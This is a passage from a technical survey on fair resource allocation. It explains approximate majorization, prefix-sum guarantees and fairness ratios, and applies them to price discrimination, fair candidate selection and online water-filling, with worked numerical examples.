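1. Divide every utility in y by α. The prefix sums of y/α are P_k(y)/α, which is at most B_k/α and therefore at most P_k(x). So x dominates y/α, and W(x) ≥ W(y/α).
2. The vector y/α is a weighted average of y, with weight 1/α, and the zero vector. By concavity, W(y/α) ≥ W(y)/α + (1 − 1/α)·W(0, ..., 0), and the last term is 0.

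Together these give W(x) ≥ W(y)/α. Goel and Meyerson scale x up instead of scaling y down, but scaling down also works when utilities have an upper limit, as probabilities do.

The factor describes the worst case, and the loss is much smaller for many functions. The geometric mean of (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) is 1.616, compared with a feasible maximum of 1.621, so a planner who judges outcomes by the geometric mean loses only 0.3 percent. The planners who lose a quarter are those who care only about the worst-off person or only about the two worst-off.

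### Logarithms and the choice of zero

The geometric mean is 0 at the zero vector, so the theorem covers it. The sum of logarithms ranks positive outcomes in the same order, but it falls to minus infinity as utilities approach 0, so the second step of the proof fails. A factor would also mean little for this sum, because changing the unit of utility adds a constant to it, which can turn a positive sum into a negative one.

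For functions that are not 0 at the zero vector, the first step still holds, and Cho and Goel (2005) state it as a separate guarantee in *Pricing for Fairness*: W(x) ≥ W(y/α) for every feasible y. That is, x is at least as good as any feasible outcome with everyone's utility divided by α. For the sum of logarithms, x falls short of the best outcome by at most n·ln α. Equivalently, its geometric mean is within a factor of α of the best outcome's.

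If W has a finite value at the zero vector, we can subtract that value from W before applying the theorem. Then x achieves at least 1/α of the best possible gain over the zero vector. Every such guarantee depends on what zero utility means.

Adding 9 to everyone's utility in the three-person set doesn't change which outcomes dominate which, but it lowers the smallest α from 1.33 to 1.03. It also moves the best compromise from (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) to (0.68, 1.65, 3.68), with both written on the original scale. We can bring α as close to 1 as we like by adding a large enough constant, so α is informative only if zero is a meaningful baseline, such as the utility of receiving nothing.

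*Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2008) measures utilities as improvements over a reference level. In its example, two people divide one unit of food. The first person's utility is the square root of their amount, and the second's is half the square root of theirs. The best compromise gives them 0.36 and 0.64 units, respectively. If each already has one unit and the planner divides one more, the best compromise based on improvements gives them 0.47 and 0.53 units of the extra food. Goel and colleagues accept this change, citing Aristotle's view that unequals should be treated unequally, in proportion to their relevant differences.

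But the change also depends on the decision to count only improvements. If we count the utility of all the food each person has, the best compromise is quite different:

| Food each person already has | Zero utility means | Division of the unit | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No food | 0.36 and 0.64 | 1.12 |
| 1 unit | The food they already have | 0.47 and 0.53 | 1.25 |
| 1 unit | No food | 0.26 and 0.74 | 1.07 |

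The last two rows describe the same people, the same food and the same possible divisions.

### Finding the best compromise

In the three-person set, we could find α by hand. For larger problems with linear constraints, Goel and Meyerson use linear programs, which computers can solve quickly.

The difficulty is to express P_k in a linear program. Writing a constraint for every group of k people is impractical, since 30 people form about 155 million groups of 15. The formula that recovers prefix sums from capped sums avoids this. For each k, choose a feasible u, a cap r and numbers z1, ..., zn to

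maximize z1 + ... + zn − (n − k)·r, subject to z_i ≤ u_i and z_i ≤ r for every i.

Raising any z_i raises the objective, so at the optimum z_i is the smaller of u_i and r. The objective is then the capped sum minus (n − k)·r. Maximizing it over the cap r gives P_k(u), and maximizing over both r and all feasible u gives B_k. For k = 2 in the three-person set, u = (0, 3, 3) and r = 3 give 0 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 3.

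Once we know every B_k, one more program finds the compromise. It uses a separate cap r_k and separate numbers z_ik for each prefix sum:

maximize φ, subject to z_ik ≤ u_i, z_ik ≤ r_k and z_1k + ... + z_nk − (n − k)·r_k ≥ φ·B_k for all i and k.

The last constraint requires P_k(u) to be at least φ·B_k for every k, so the smallest α is 1/φ. For 30 people, this program adds 931 variables and 1,830 constraints to those that describe the feasible set. The method also works for convex sets with curved boundaries, as long as there is an efficient way to test whether an outcome is feasible and, if it isn't, to find a linear constraint it violates.

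### Upper bounds from averaging

If the feasible set is convex, some outcome has α ≤ n. One such outcome is the average of n outcomes, where the kth reaches B_k. Prefix sums are concave, so the kth prefix sum of this average is at least the mean of the n outcomes' kth prefix sums. One of those n sums is B_k and none is negative, so their mean is at least B_k/n.

We can often do better by averaging fewer outcomes or weighting them differently. In the three-person set, (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3) together reach all three best values, so their plain average, (0.5, 2, 3.5), has α = 2. Giving (1, 1, 4) a weight of 3/4 produces the best compromise, (0.75, 1.5, 3.75).

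Without convexity, α has no such limit. If the only options for two people are (1, 1) and (0, 100), then (1, 1) reaches 2 percent of the best total, and (0, 100) reaches none of the best minimum. Allowing lotteries between them, at any odds, makes the set of expected utilities convex. A fair coin toss gives (0.5, 50.5), which is half of the best minimum and 51 percent of the best total. The coin toss does not help if the test is applied after it lands, because the outcome is then (1, 1) or (0, 100).

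For a large population, a factor of n is a poor guarantee. Goel and Meyerson obtain a much smaller one when the best average utility is not too far above the best minimum. Let I = B_n/(n·B_1), which is the ratio between these two. Goel and colleagues call it the inhomogeneity of the problem and show that some outcome has

α ≤ 2 + 2⌊log2 I⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The idea is that a few outcomes can do nearly as well as all n in the average.

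The average utility of the k worst-off people never falls as k grows, because each additional person is at least as well off as those already counted. So B_k/k never falls either, and it goes from B_1 to I times B_1. We can sort the values of k into classes, so that B_k/k is between 1 and 2 times B_1 in the first class, between 2 and 4 times B_1 in the next, and so on. There are at most m = 1 + ⌊log2 I⌋ classes.

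From each class, take the smallest k, call it s, and choose an outcome x that reaches B_s. For any other k in the class,

P_k(x)/k ≥ P_s(x)/s = B_s/s ≥ ½·B_k/k.

So x reaches at least half of B_k for every k in its class. The average of the m chosen outcomes therefore reaches at least B_k/(2m) for every k, which gives the bound.

If the best average is 1,000 times the best minimum, the bound is 20, whether there are a thousand people or a billion. For small problems, the bound can be weaker than n. In the three-person set, I = 2 and the bound is 4, while n is 3 and the true value is 4/3.

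### How good are these bounds?

A water-sharing problem, also from Goel and colleagues, shows that the logarithm is unavoidable. A canal supplies n farmers, and some water leaks on the way. Delivering 1 unit to the nearest farmer takes 1 unit from the canal, delivering 1 unit to the second nearest takes 2, and so on. Each farmer's utility is the amount of water that reaches them.

The cheapest way to deliver a given list of amounts is to send the largest to the nearest farmer, the second largest to the next, and so on. This takes 1 times the largest amount, plus 2 times the second largest, and so on. The largest amount appears in just one prefix sum, P_n, and the second largest appears in P_n and P_{n−1}. Continuing in this way, the water needed is exactly P_1 + ... + P_n. If the canal holds C units, every feasible outcome therefore has prefix sums that add up to at most C. An α-majorized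 outcome must then satisfy

B_1 + ... + B_n ≤ α·C.

With three farmers and 18 units, delivering 3 units to each gives B_1 = 3 and B_2 = 6, and sending everything to the nearest farmer gives B_3 = 18. These add up to 27, so α is at least 27/18 = 1.5. Delivering 8 units to the nearest farmer and 2 to each of the others achieves α = 1.5.

With more farmers, the best values include C, C/3, C/5 and so on, so α grows at least as fast as 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., which is logarithmic in n and, since I = (n + 1)/2, also in I. For 1,000 farmers, the smallest α is about 4.3 and the bound is 18. A better proof could reduce the constants but not remove the logarithm.

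In the network where Ann and Carol each use one of two links and Bob uses both, giving Bob 0.4 units and the others 0.6 each reaches four-fifths of both the best minimum and the best total, so α = 1.25. Goel and Meyerson prove that any network with n nodes has a division whose α grows no faster than log n, even when link capacities differ enormously. If one pair gives up 1 unit of flow, it frees 1 unit on each of at most n links, so the others can gain at most n units. Very large and very small flows therefore rarely compete for the same capacity.

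For convex sets in general, a factor close to n can be necessary. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints*, which supplied the earlier example of a fair lottery with unfair utilities, also has a construction in which everyone values the resource equally. Choose a number M much larger than n². The feasible outcomes are all averages of n vectors, where the jth vector gives M^j to person j and everyone after them, and nothing to anyone before. With three people and M = 1,000, the vectors are:

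| Vector | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Prefix sum it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | P_1 |
| Second | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | P_2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | P_3 |

Let p_j be the weight on the jth vector. Later people never have less than earlier ones, so P_j is the total of the first j people, and its best value is B_j = M^j. Vectors after the jth add nothing to P_j. Vectors before it add at most n·M^(j−1) in total, which is tiny compared with M^j. So

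B_j/α ≤ P_j ≤ p_j·M^j + n·M^(j−1), and therefore 1/α ≤ p_j + n/M.

This must hold for all n values of j, and the weights add up to 1, so summing over j gives n/α ≤ 1 + n²/M, or α ≥ n/(1 + n²/M). For the three vectors in the table, α is at least 2.97, and equal weights give α = 3.

The averaging bound of n is therefore nearly the best possible for convex sets in general. But the example needs very large differences in utility because, by the logarithmic bound, α can grow in proportion to n only if I grows exponentially with n. If the best average is at most a million times the best minimum, some outcome has α ≤ 40, however many people there are.

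### Why costs are harder

For burdens such as travel distances or workloads, an outcome x is within a factor of α if, for every k, the sum of its k largest entries is at most α times the smallest feasible value of that sum. Then C(x/α) ≤ C(y) for every feasible outcome y and every symmetric, monotone, convex cost function C. Goel and Meyerson divide the burdens by α rather than require C(x) ≤ α·C(y), because convex functions can be arbitrarily steep. For example, doubling every load quadruples the sum of squares and can multiply a steeper function by a million.

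For costs, no bound like the logarithmic one exists. Goel and Meyerson show this with a facility-location problem. There are n people, with (n − 1)/2 in each of two towns that are 1 mile apart, and one person in a village √n miles from both. The planner can open two clinics. With 81 people, each town has 40 residents and the village is 9 miles away:

| Clinics | Longest trip | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
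| One town and the village | 1 | 40 |
| Both towns | 9 | 9 |

The first option's total is 40/9, or about 4.4, times the smallest possible total, and the second option's longest trip is 9 times the shortest possible. The best single choice is therefore off by a factor of about 4.4. In general, the two factors are (n − 1)/(2√n) and √n, and the smaller is about √n/2. Goel and Meyerson give a lower bound of √n, which is too high by a factor of about 2.

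Averaging several outcomes does not solve the problem, because the average includes a fraction of the worst costs as well as the best. The average of utilities 0 and 100 is 50, half of the best, but the average of costs 1 and 100 is 50.5, about 50 times the best. In the clinic problem, even a lottery over locations leaves a factor of about 0.4√n for large n.

A larger budget does help, because the planner can then open every clinic that appears in any of several solutions instead of averaging them. Goel and Meyerson show that about log n solutions are enough to represent all the objectives, so opening log n times as many clinics reduces the factor to a constant.

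Some cost problems have good compromises without any extra budget. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, prove that when the costs are jobs' finishing times, some schedule is always within a factor of 4 of the best possible for every symmetric, monotone norm. Norms are convex cost functions that double when all costs double. Partial schedules can run one after another, so the planner can combine them and keep the early finishing times. *Online Correlation Clustering* (2025) describes another case, grouping items so that few pairs are wrongly separated or wrongly put together. A single grouping can be nearly as good as possible for both the total number of errors and the largest number affecting any one item.

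But dividing work among people of different speeds can be as hard as placing clinics. Suppose 100 workers must do 100 identical jobs. One worker needs 1 hour per job and the others need 10. Giving everyone one job limits the longest shift to 10 hours but takes 991 hours of work in total. Giving the fast worker every job takes only 100 hours in total, but the longest shift is then also 100 hours. Each schedule is about 10 times worse than the best on one of the two measures. Gupta and colleagues show that with d workers, there are cases where every schedule is off by a factor proportional to √d.

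### The fairness ratio as a ranking

Goel and colleagues use the smallest α to rank feasible outcomes. They define the fairness ratio of x as the lowest value of W(x)/W(best), where W can be any function in the class and W(best) is its largest feasible value. By the equivalence theorem, this equals

φ(x) = min over k of P_k(x)/B_k,

or 1/α. The best compromise in the three-person set has a fairness ratio of 0.75.

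Unlike dominance, the fairness ratio φ ranks every pair of outcomes, and it never ranks an outcome strictly above one that dominates it. Using φ still means choosing a welfare function, because φ is one. As Goel and colleagues point out, it is symmetric, monotone and concave, and it is 0 at the zero vector. Unlike an ordinary welfare function, it depends on which other outcomes are feasible.

Suppose two people can have (2, 8) or (3, 5). The best minimum is 3 and the best total is 10, so (2, 8) has a fairness ratio of 0.67 and (3, 5) ranks higher with 0.8. If (0, 20) also becomes available, the best total rises to 20. The ratio of (2, 8) falls to 0.5 and that of (3, 5) to 0.4, so (2, 8) now ranks higher, even though the new option's own ratio is 0. Adding an option can likewise change which of the original outcomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects. Goel and colleagues show that for two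 people, the outcome with the highest fairness ratio is that rule's solution if B_1 and B_2 − B_1 are used as the two people's largest possible gains.

Another weakness is that one outcome can dominate another even when both have the highest ratio. One of Goel and colleagues' examples shows this, although they describe the outcomes with the highest ratio as undominated. With the numbers multiplied by 6, four people's utilities must satisfy 2u1 + u4 = 18 and u2 + u3 = 12. Both (5, 6, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 7, 8) have the highest possible fairness ratio, 5/6, but the first dominates the second. The ratio depends only on the worst shortfall, so an improvement elsewhere may not change it. A planner can avoid a dominated outcome by choosing the tied outcome that maximizes a strictly increasing, strictly concave function, such as the sum of the square roots of the utilities.

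The fairness ratio also takes into account welfare functions that planners may not hold. If the planners in the three-person problem all use power means with p ≤ 1, they can choose (1, 1, 4), which reaches at least 97 percent of the maximum for every such p. The outcome with the highest fairness ratio reaches only 75 percent of the maximum for the planner who cares about the minimum. That outcome gives up much of the minimum to satisfy someone who cares only about the total of the two worst-off, a view that no power mean represents.

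### Offering several outcomes instead of one

If no single outcome is close enough to the best for everyone, a planner can prepare a short list of outcomes. Gupta and colleagues call a set of feasible outcomes an α-approximate portfolio if, for every welfare or cost function in some class, at least one outcome in the set is within a factor of α of the best under that function. A portfolio with one outcome is a single compromise like those discussed so far.

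Suppose planners use power means with p ≤ 1 to compare the outcomes (4, 4, 4), (2, 6, 10) and (1, 2, 20). The best single choice, (4, 4, 4), reaches only 52 percent of the maximum when p = 1. A portfolio of (4, 4, 4) and (2, 6, 10) reaches at least 78 percent for every p ≤ 1.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, construct such lists for policies that affect several groups. Their algorithm starts with a p so low that the power mean is almost the minimum and finds the best policy for it. It then raises p until it can no longer guarantee that this policy reaches the required fraction of the best achievable power mean, adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats until p = 1. The list stays short because the best achievable power mean must rise by a certain factor before each addition, and it can rise by at most a factor of κ, the ratio of the largest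 to the smallest possible reward, over the whole range. The number of policies therefore grows with ln κ and does not depend on the number of groups.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated problem of distributing aid after a disaster and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organization that sends health messages to mothers. ARMMAN's health workers can also phone a limited number of mothers each week, and a policy determines whom they call. The table gives the lowest fraction of the maximum that the list reached for any p they checked:

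| Policies in the list | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Two policies chosen at random reached only 0.568 and 0.545. In both problems, the algorithm chose from a fixed collection of policies the researchers had already trained, so the maximum is only the best within that collection.

*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) proves a similar result for costs, using families of objectives that run from the total cost to the largest cost. If the planner can find the best solution for each objective, then with N groups of people, a portfolio within a factor of 1 + ε needs a number of solutions proportional to (log N)/ε. The paper applies this result to placing pharmacies, where officials can compare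 a few maps instead of debating which exponent to use.

These short lists rely on a narrow class of functions. For a single outcome, checking the n prefix sums is enough to cover every function in the larger class, but this is not enough for a portfolio. In the three-person set, (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3) together reach the best value of every prefix sum. Let W be the smaller of 10·P_1 and P_2/3, which is symmetric, monotone and concave. W is 0.67 at (1, 1, 4) and 0 at (0, 3, 3), but 0.97 at (0.1, 2.8, 3.1), so the portfolio is off by a factor of 1.45. The single compromise (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) scores 0.75 and is off by a factor of only 1.29. The proof for a single outcome works because the same outcome passes every prefix-sum check and therefore dominates a scaled-down version of every alternative. In a portfolio, different outcomes can pass different checks, and there may be no single outcome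 that dominates the scaled-down alternative.

Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe work-sharing problems in which, for every k, one of two schedules nearly minimizes the sum of the k largest loads. But as the number of workers grows, no fixed number of schedules is enough to stay within a constant factor of the optimum for every cost that weights loads by rank. For some other feasible sets, the number of outcomes needed grows almost as fast as a power of n, the number of people, even if the allowed factor is as large as log n.

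Work on clustering has led to the same approach. *FPT Approximations for Fair Sum of Radii with Outliers and General Norm Objectives* (2026) notes that the best solutions for different norms can be far apart, and gives an algorithm for producing a small list of solutions that covers all symmetric, monotone norms. The planners still need a vote, or an argument about how much priority the worst-off should have, to choose from the list.

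## What has the criterion delivered in pricing, selection and online allocation?

For convex feasible sets in general, no guarantee can be much better than a factor of n, the number of people, but some specific problems allow better ones. In a pricing problem, some outcome is always within a factor of 8, regardless of the number of buyers. In a selection problem, the factor grows with the logarithm of the range of candidates' qualities. When resources arrive one after another, a simple rule has the best possible worst case for every welfare function in the class.

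### Dividing surplus among buyers

Suppose a seller has unlimited copies of a good and each buyer wants one. Thirty buyers value it at 1, 30 at 2, 30 at 5 and 30 at 6. The seller knows this but can't tell the buyers apart. A price of 5 earns the most revenue, 300, and only the buyers with value 6 gain anything.

An intermediary that knows each buyer's value, such as an online marketplace, can change this without setting prices. It sorts the buyers into groups and tells the seller which group each buyer is in. The seller then charges each group the price that earns the most from it, or the lower price if two tie. The utility vector lists each buyer's expected surplus, and the intermediary chooses the sorting, which may be random.

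If the intermediary reveals every value exactly, the seller charges all buyers their full value and no buyer gains. Grouping buyers with different values together can help some of them. In a group of 15 buyers with value 1 and 15 with value 2, a price of 1 and a price of 2 both earn 30, so the seller charges 1. The buyers with value 2 gain 1 each because the buyers with value 1 keep the price low.

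Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris proved in 2015 that some sorting always gets everyone to buy while the seller earns no more than from a single price. This gives buyers the largest possible total surplus. But several sortings can achieve it, and they may divide the surplus very differently. In *Fair Price Discrimination*, Banerjee and colleagues compare two of them for these four values:

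| Information given to the seller | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 5 | Value 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First surplus-maximizing sorting | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Second surplus-maximizing sorting | 0 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 4 |

Neither of the last two rows dominates the other, because the second-to-last row has the larger P_2 (0.40 against 0.14) and the last row has the larger P_3 (1.57 against 1.00).

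### Why there may be no best sorting

A sorting that dominated all others would have to maximize total surplus, and that can be very costly for some buyers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any fixed factor, there are markets where every surplus-maximizing sorting misses it. Here is one case from their proof, with 99 buyers at value 1, 101 at value 10 and 1,010 at value 11:

| Sorting | Value 1 | Value 10 | Value 11 | Total for all buyers |
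|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that maximizes total surplus | 0 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1,109 |
| An alternative | 0 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 999 |

The alternative lowers the total by a tenth but makes the smallest positive surplus ten times as large. It puts all the buyers with value 1 in a group with 11 of the buyers with value 10, who then pay 1. To maximize the total, the intermediary has to put 10 buyers with value 11 and one with value 10 in that group instead.

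In some markets, no sorting comes close to the best on every prefix sum, even if it doesn't have to maximize the total. Suppose 10 buyers have value 1, 1,000 have value 1.01 and 1,000 have value 2.01. The buyers with value 1.01 gain only when the price is 1, and they gain just 0.01 each. The seller charges a group 1 only if it has at most 100 higher-value buyers for each buyer with value 1, so at most 1,000 higher-value buyers can pay 1.

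Let φ be the share of middle buyers who pay 1. At most 1,000(1 − φ) high-value buyers can then also pay 1. The remaining middle buyers can bring the price down to 1.01 for about as many other high-value buyers. High-value buyers in both groups gain about 1 each, so the total surplus is at most roughly 2,000(1 − φ), while the largest feasible total is about 1,000. The smallest surplus among the middle and high-value buyers is at most about φ times its largest feasible value. An α-majorized sorting therefore needs φ ≥ 1/α and 2(1 − φ) ≥ 1/α, which together give α ≥ 1.5. The approximations become exact as the gap of 0.01 shrinks to zero, so no factor below 1.5 is achievable in every market.

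### How one sorting gets within a factor of 8

Banerjee and colleagues' main theorem is that every market has a sorting that is 8-majorized, gets everyone to buy, and never gives a higher-value buyer less expected surplus than a lower-value one. Their construction first splits the buyers at each value equally into helpers, who keep prices low for higher-value buyers, and recipients, who receive such help. It then repeatedly pairs the lowest-value remaining helpers with the lowest-value recipients above them, in proportions that make the seller indifferent between the two values as prices.

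With 30 buyers at each of the values 1, 2, 5 and 6, this produces three groups:

| Helpers | Recipients | Price | Recipients' total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with value 1 | 15 with value 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 15 with value 2 | 10 with value 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 with value 5 | 15 with value 6 | 5 | 15 |

Everyone else pays their full value. The average surpluses are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. In every group, the recipients' total surplus equals the helpers' total value, because the seller earns the same at either price.

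To see how good this is, take all buyers with the k lowest values. Let V be their total value and R the most a seller could earn from them alone with a single price. Under any sorting, their total surplus is at most V − R, because higher-value buyers can only raise the prices this group faces, and a seller with more information earns at least R from the group.

The procedure achieves at least a quarter of this bound. Suppose we stop the procedure once it has made every pairing with recipients among these buyers, and let v be the lowest value with helpers left over.

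1. All the helpers with values below v have been used, so the surplus is at least half the total value of the buyers below v.
2. All the recipients with values above v have been paired, at prices no higher than v. The surplus is therefore also at least half of what all buyers above v would gain at a price of v.
3. Adding the two shows that twice the surplus is at least half of V minus the revenue from charging v to everyone who would pay it. That revenue is at most R, so the surplus is at least (V − R)/4.

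This result ranks buyers by value, but prefix sums rank them by surplus. The order differs in the example, where buyers with value 6 gain less than those with value 5. The second stage finds runs of values where this happens and averages the surplus over each run, giving 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. If anyone has less than half of their averaged amount, it transfers helpers to them from buyers who have more than their own averaged amount. This loses another factor of 2, for a total of 8. In the example nobody is below half, so no helpers move.

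A final step cuts everyone's surplus to exactly half the averaged amount, here 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so that surplus never falls as value rises. The cuts only lower surpluses, so the factor of 8 holds without them, and a planner with a monotone welfare function has no reason to make them.

The guarantee offers limited help to some buyers. Those with the lowest value always have zero surplus, because no group's price is below the lowest value in that group. The minimum and the geometric mean of surplus are therefore 0 under every sorting, which makes the factor of 8 trivial for both measures. The theorem also compares the sorting with the best possible sorting, not with a single price. In the example, buyers with value 6 gain 1 under a single price but only 0.375 under the final sorting, while the seller's revenue, counting one buyer at each value, rises from 10 to 13.

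### Choosing a candidate

In *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection*, Banerjee and colleagues consider a decision-maker who selects the one candidate with the highest expected quality. Each candidate's quality is drawn independently from a known distribution. An intermediary decides how to break ties and how much to reveal about each candidate's quality, for example by designing an application form. A candidate's utility is their quality if selected and 0 otherwise, and the utility vector lists each candidate's expected utility before anyone's quality is known.

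Suppose one candidate certainly has quality 2, and nine others each have quality 1 or 3 with equal chance. If the form reveals everything, the first candidate wins only when all nine others have quality 1. This happens with probability 1/2^9, so the first candidate's expected utility is 2/2^9, or about 0.004. If the form reveals nothing, all ten have an expected quality of 2. A fair lottery among them gives each an expected utility of 2/10, about 51 times what the first candidate gets under full disclosure.

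No disclosure isn't the best policy either. Suppose the form identifies a candidate of quality 3 with a probability of about 39 percent and otherwise reveals nothing. Candidates who are not identified then have an expected quality of about 1.76, so the first candidate wins whenever nobody is identified, which has a probability of 1/7. Otherwise one of the identified candidates wins. Everyone's expected utility is 2/7:

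| Disclosure | Candidate with quality 2 | Each of the nine others | Total | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.004 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 73 |
| None | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Partial | 0.286 | 0.286 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

The partial policy makes all ten candidates better off than no disclosure does, and it achieves the highest possible minimum utility. If the first candidate wins with probability p, their utility is 2p and the other nine have at most 3(1 − p) in total, so the minimum is highest when 2p = (1 − p)/3, or p = 1/7.

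Banerjee and colleagues show that if every quality is either 0 or 1, full disclosure with a suitable tie-breaking rule dominates every other policy. The earlier two-person example with caps of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.72 fits this case. The two candidates are independently suitable with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, so at least one is suitable with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Selecting the first candidate whenever they are suitable, and otherwise the second if suitable, gives the dominating outcome (0.3, 0.42).

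### Pooling candidates at a common expected quality

For general qualities between 1 and V, the method relies on making candidates look alike. Suppose two candidates each have an equal chance of quality 1 or 5, and a third always has quality 2. With no disclosure, the third is never selected, because the others have an expected quality of 3. With full disclosure, the third is selected a quarter of the time, for an expected utility of 0.5.

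The intermediary can instead pool each of the first two candidates whenever their quality is 1, and one-third of the time when it is 5. A pooled candidate then has expected quality 2, the same as the third candidate. Each of the two is pooled with probability 2/3, so both are pooled with probability 4/9. The third candidate can win the tie in that case, which raises their expected utility to 8/9, the highest possible minimum. Total expected utility falls from 4.25 under full disclosure to 3.67.

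The general method, which Banerjee and colleagues call Single Mean, has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 1 to V into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times their lower end. There are about (log V)/ε of them. Choose one at random.
2. For each candidate separately, design the form so that their expected quality falls in this interval with the highest possible probability.
3. Calculate how to divide the chances of selection among the pooled candidates. With the forms fixed, a relaxed version of this problem is a flow from a single source to several destinations, so it has a least-majorized solution.
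4. If someone's expected quality is above the interval, select the candidate with the highest. Otherwise, go through the pooled candidates in random order and select each with a probability based on the calculated solution.

The logarithm comes from the random choice of interval. Under any policy, we can split a candidate's expected utility by the interval their expected quality is in when they win. Choosing one of K intervals at random preserves 1/K of each part. The last step loses at most another factor of 2, because someone else may have won before a candidate's turn comes. The overall factor is proportional to (log V)/ε and does not depend on the number of candidates.

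The theorem assumes a decision-maker who is willing to pick any candidate whose expected quality is within a factor of 1 + ε of the highest. With ε = 0.1, the decision-maker must sometimes accept a candidate with expected quality 2.0 when one with 2.2 is available. The benchmark is the best that any policy can achieve with a decision-maker who always picks the highest, so the method has slightly more freedom than the policies it is compared with.

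For V = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 49 intervals, and the losses in the proof multiply to a factor of about 108. So the general averaging bound of n is stronger unless there are more than 108 candidates.

### Why no constant factor is possible

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a factor of (log log V)/3 or better. Their example has n candidates, where candidate i has quality i + 1 with probability 1/i and quality 1 otherwise. Every candidate has an expected quality of 2, but quality varies more for later candidates.

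For each k, some policy gives the k worst-off candidates a substantial total. A single policy that comes within a factor of α on every prefix sum must therefore give enough to candidate 1, to candidates 1 and 2 together, and so on. Candidate i's utility is at most i + 1 times their probability of being selected, so meeting each requirement uses up some probability. Together, the requirements force the selection probabilities to sum to at least (log log V)/(3α). That sum can't exceed 1, so α must be at least (log log V)/3. The argument doesn't depend on the decision-maker's preferences, so the bound holds even for one who is willing to select any candidate.

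This rules out a constant factor like the 8 in pricing, but the bound is very weak in practice. With natural logarithms, (log log V)/3 exceeds 1 only when the highest quality is more than about 500 million times the lowest. For ordinary ranges, the theorem does not rule out a small constant.

### Selecting several people under constraints

*Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* extends these results from choosing one person to any allocation problem whose feasible set is a polymatroid. Examples include hiring a fixed number of engineers with a quota for each specialty, and dividing a research budget with caps on funding for each institution and field. The decision-maker maximizes the sum of each person's expected quality multiplied by the amount that person receives.

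If the policy must reveal everything, some way of breaking ties dominates all the others. A decision-maker who maximizes total quality serves people of higher quality first, so the only choices left are among people of equal quality. Utility is now the allocation multiplied by quality, so these people's allocations are all multiplied by the same number, which preserves the polymatroid structure. Multiplying allocations by different numbers can destroy that structure, as in the earlier lottery between pairs. If two grants are available for proposals of quality 3, 2 and 2, the first proposal gets one grant and the other two can share the remaining grant by lottery, which gives utilities of (3, 1, 1).

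For policies that can hide information, the paper combines this result with pooling and again obtains a factor logarithmic in V. This bound requires that qualities be independent and that the intermediary design each person's signal separately. The decision-maker is again only approximately optimal, this time because they sort expected qualities into intervals and treat everyone in the same interval alike.

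### Dividing resources as they arrive

In the third application, online allocation, divisible resources arrive one at a time, each with a list of eligible people. The planner must divide each resource immediately and completely, without knowing what will come next. A person's utility is the total amount they receive. Water-filling always gives to the eligible people who have the least so far, and raises their totals together once they are equal.

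*Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* includes an example with four people, here called Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan:

| Arrival | Eligible | Totals under water-filling | Totals with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Bob, Dan | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 5 units | Ann, Bob, Carol | (2, 2, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1, 1) |
| 2 units | Carol | (2, 2, 4, 1) | (3, 2, 3, 1) |
| 1 unit | Bob, Dan | (2, 2, 4, 2) | (3, 3, 3, 1) |
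| 2 units | Carol, Dan | (2, 2, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 3, 3) |

The last column shows the benchmark, the best division for someone who knows the whole sequence in advance. Every sequence has one outcome that dominates all the others, so the benchmark is the same for every welfare function. Water-filling does worse here because it gave Carol 2 units just before she received 2 more that only she could use.

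No rule can always avoid such mistakes. Suppose 1 unit arrives that Ann and Bob can both use, followed by 1 unit that only one of them can use. Water-filling splits the first unit equally and ends with ½ and 1½, although (1, 1) was possible. If a rule gives Ann less than half of the first unit, the second might be for Bob alone, and Ann would end up with less than ½.

The main theorem generalizes this argument. Take any sequence E and any other rule A, which may be random. There is another sequence E′, with the same number of people, number of arrivals and total amount, for which both of the following hold:

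- The outcome of water-filling on E dominates the expected outcome of A on E′.
- The best outcome in hindsight for E′ dominates the best outcome in hindsight for E.

So however badly water-filling does on one sequence, A does at least as badly on another sequence, E′, where at least as much was possible. In E′, the lists of eligible people only shrink, and the people who drop out are chosen so that those left with the least cannot catch up later.

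It follows that water-filling has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall, where the shortfall is c·W(best in hindsight) − W(achieved) for any positive constant c. For any Schur-concave W, no deterministic rule does better, even one that is designed for that W and knows the number of people, the number of arrivals and the total amount. For symmetric concave W, no random rule has a smaller worst-case expected shortfall either.

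The restriction to concave functions matters for random rules. In the example with Ann and Bob, water-filling always scores 0 on the earlier non-concave function, which equals 1 if both people have more than ½ and 0 otherwise. A coin toss that gives the whole first unit to one of them scores 1 half the time, because the second unit may then go to the other.

### The best worst case can still be bad

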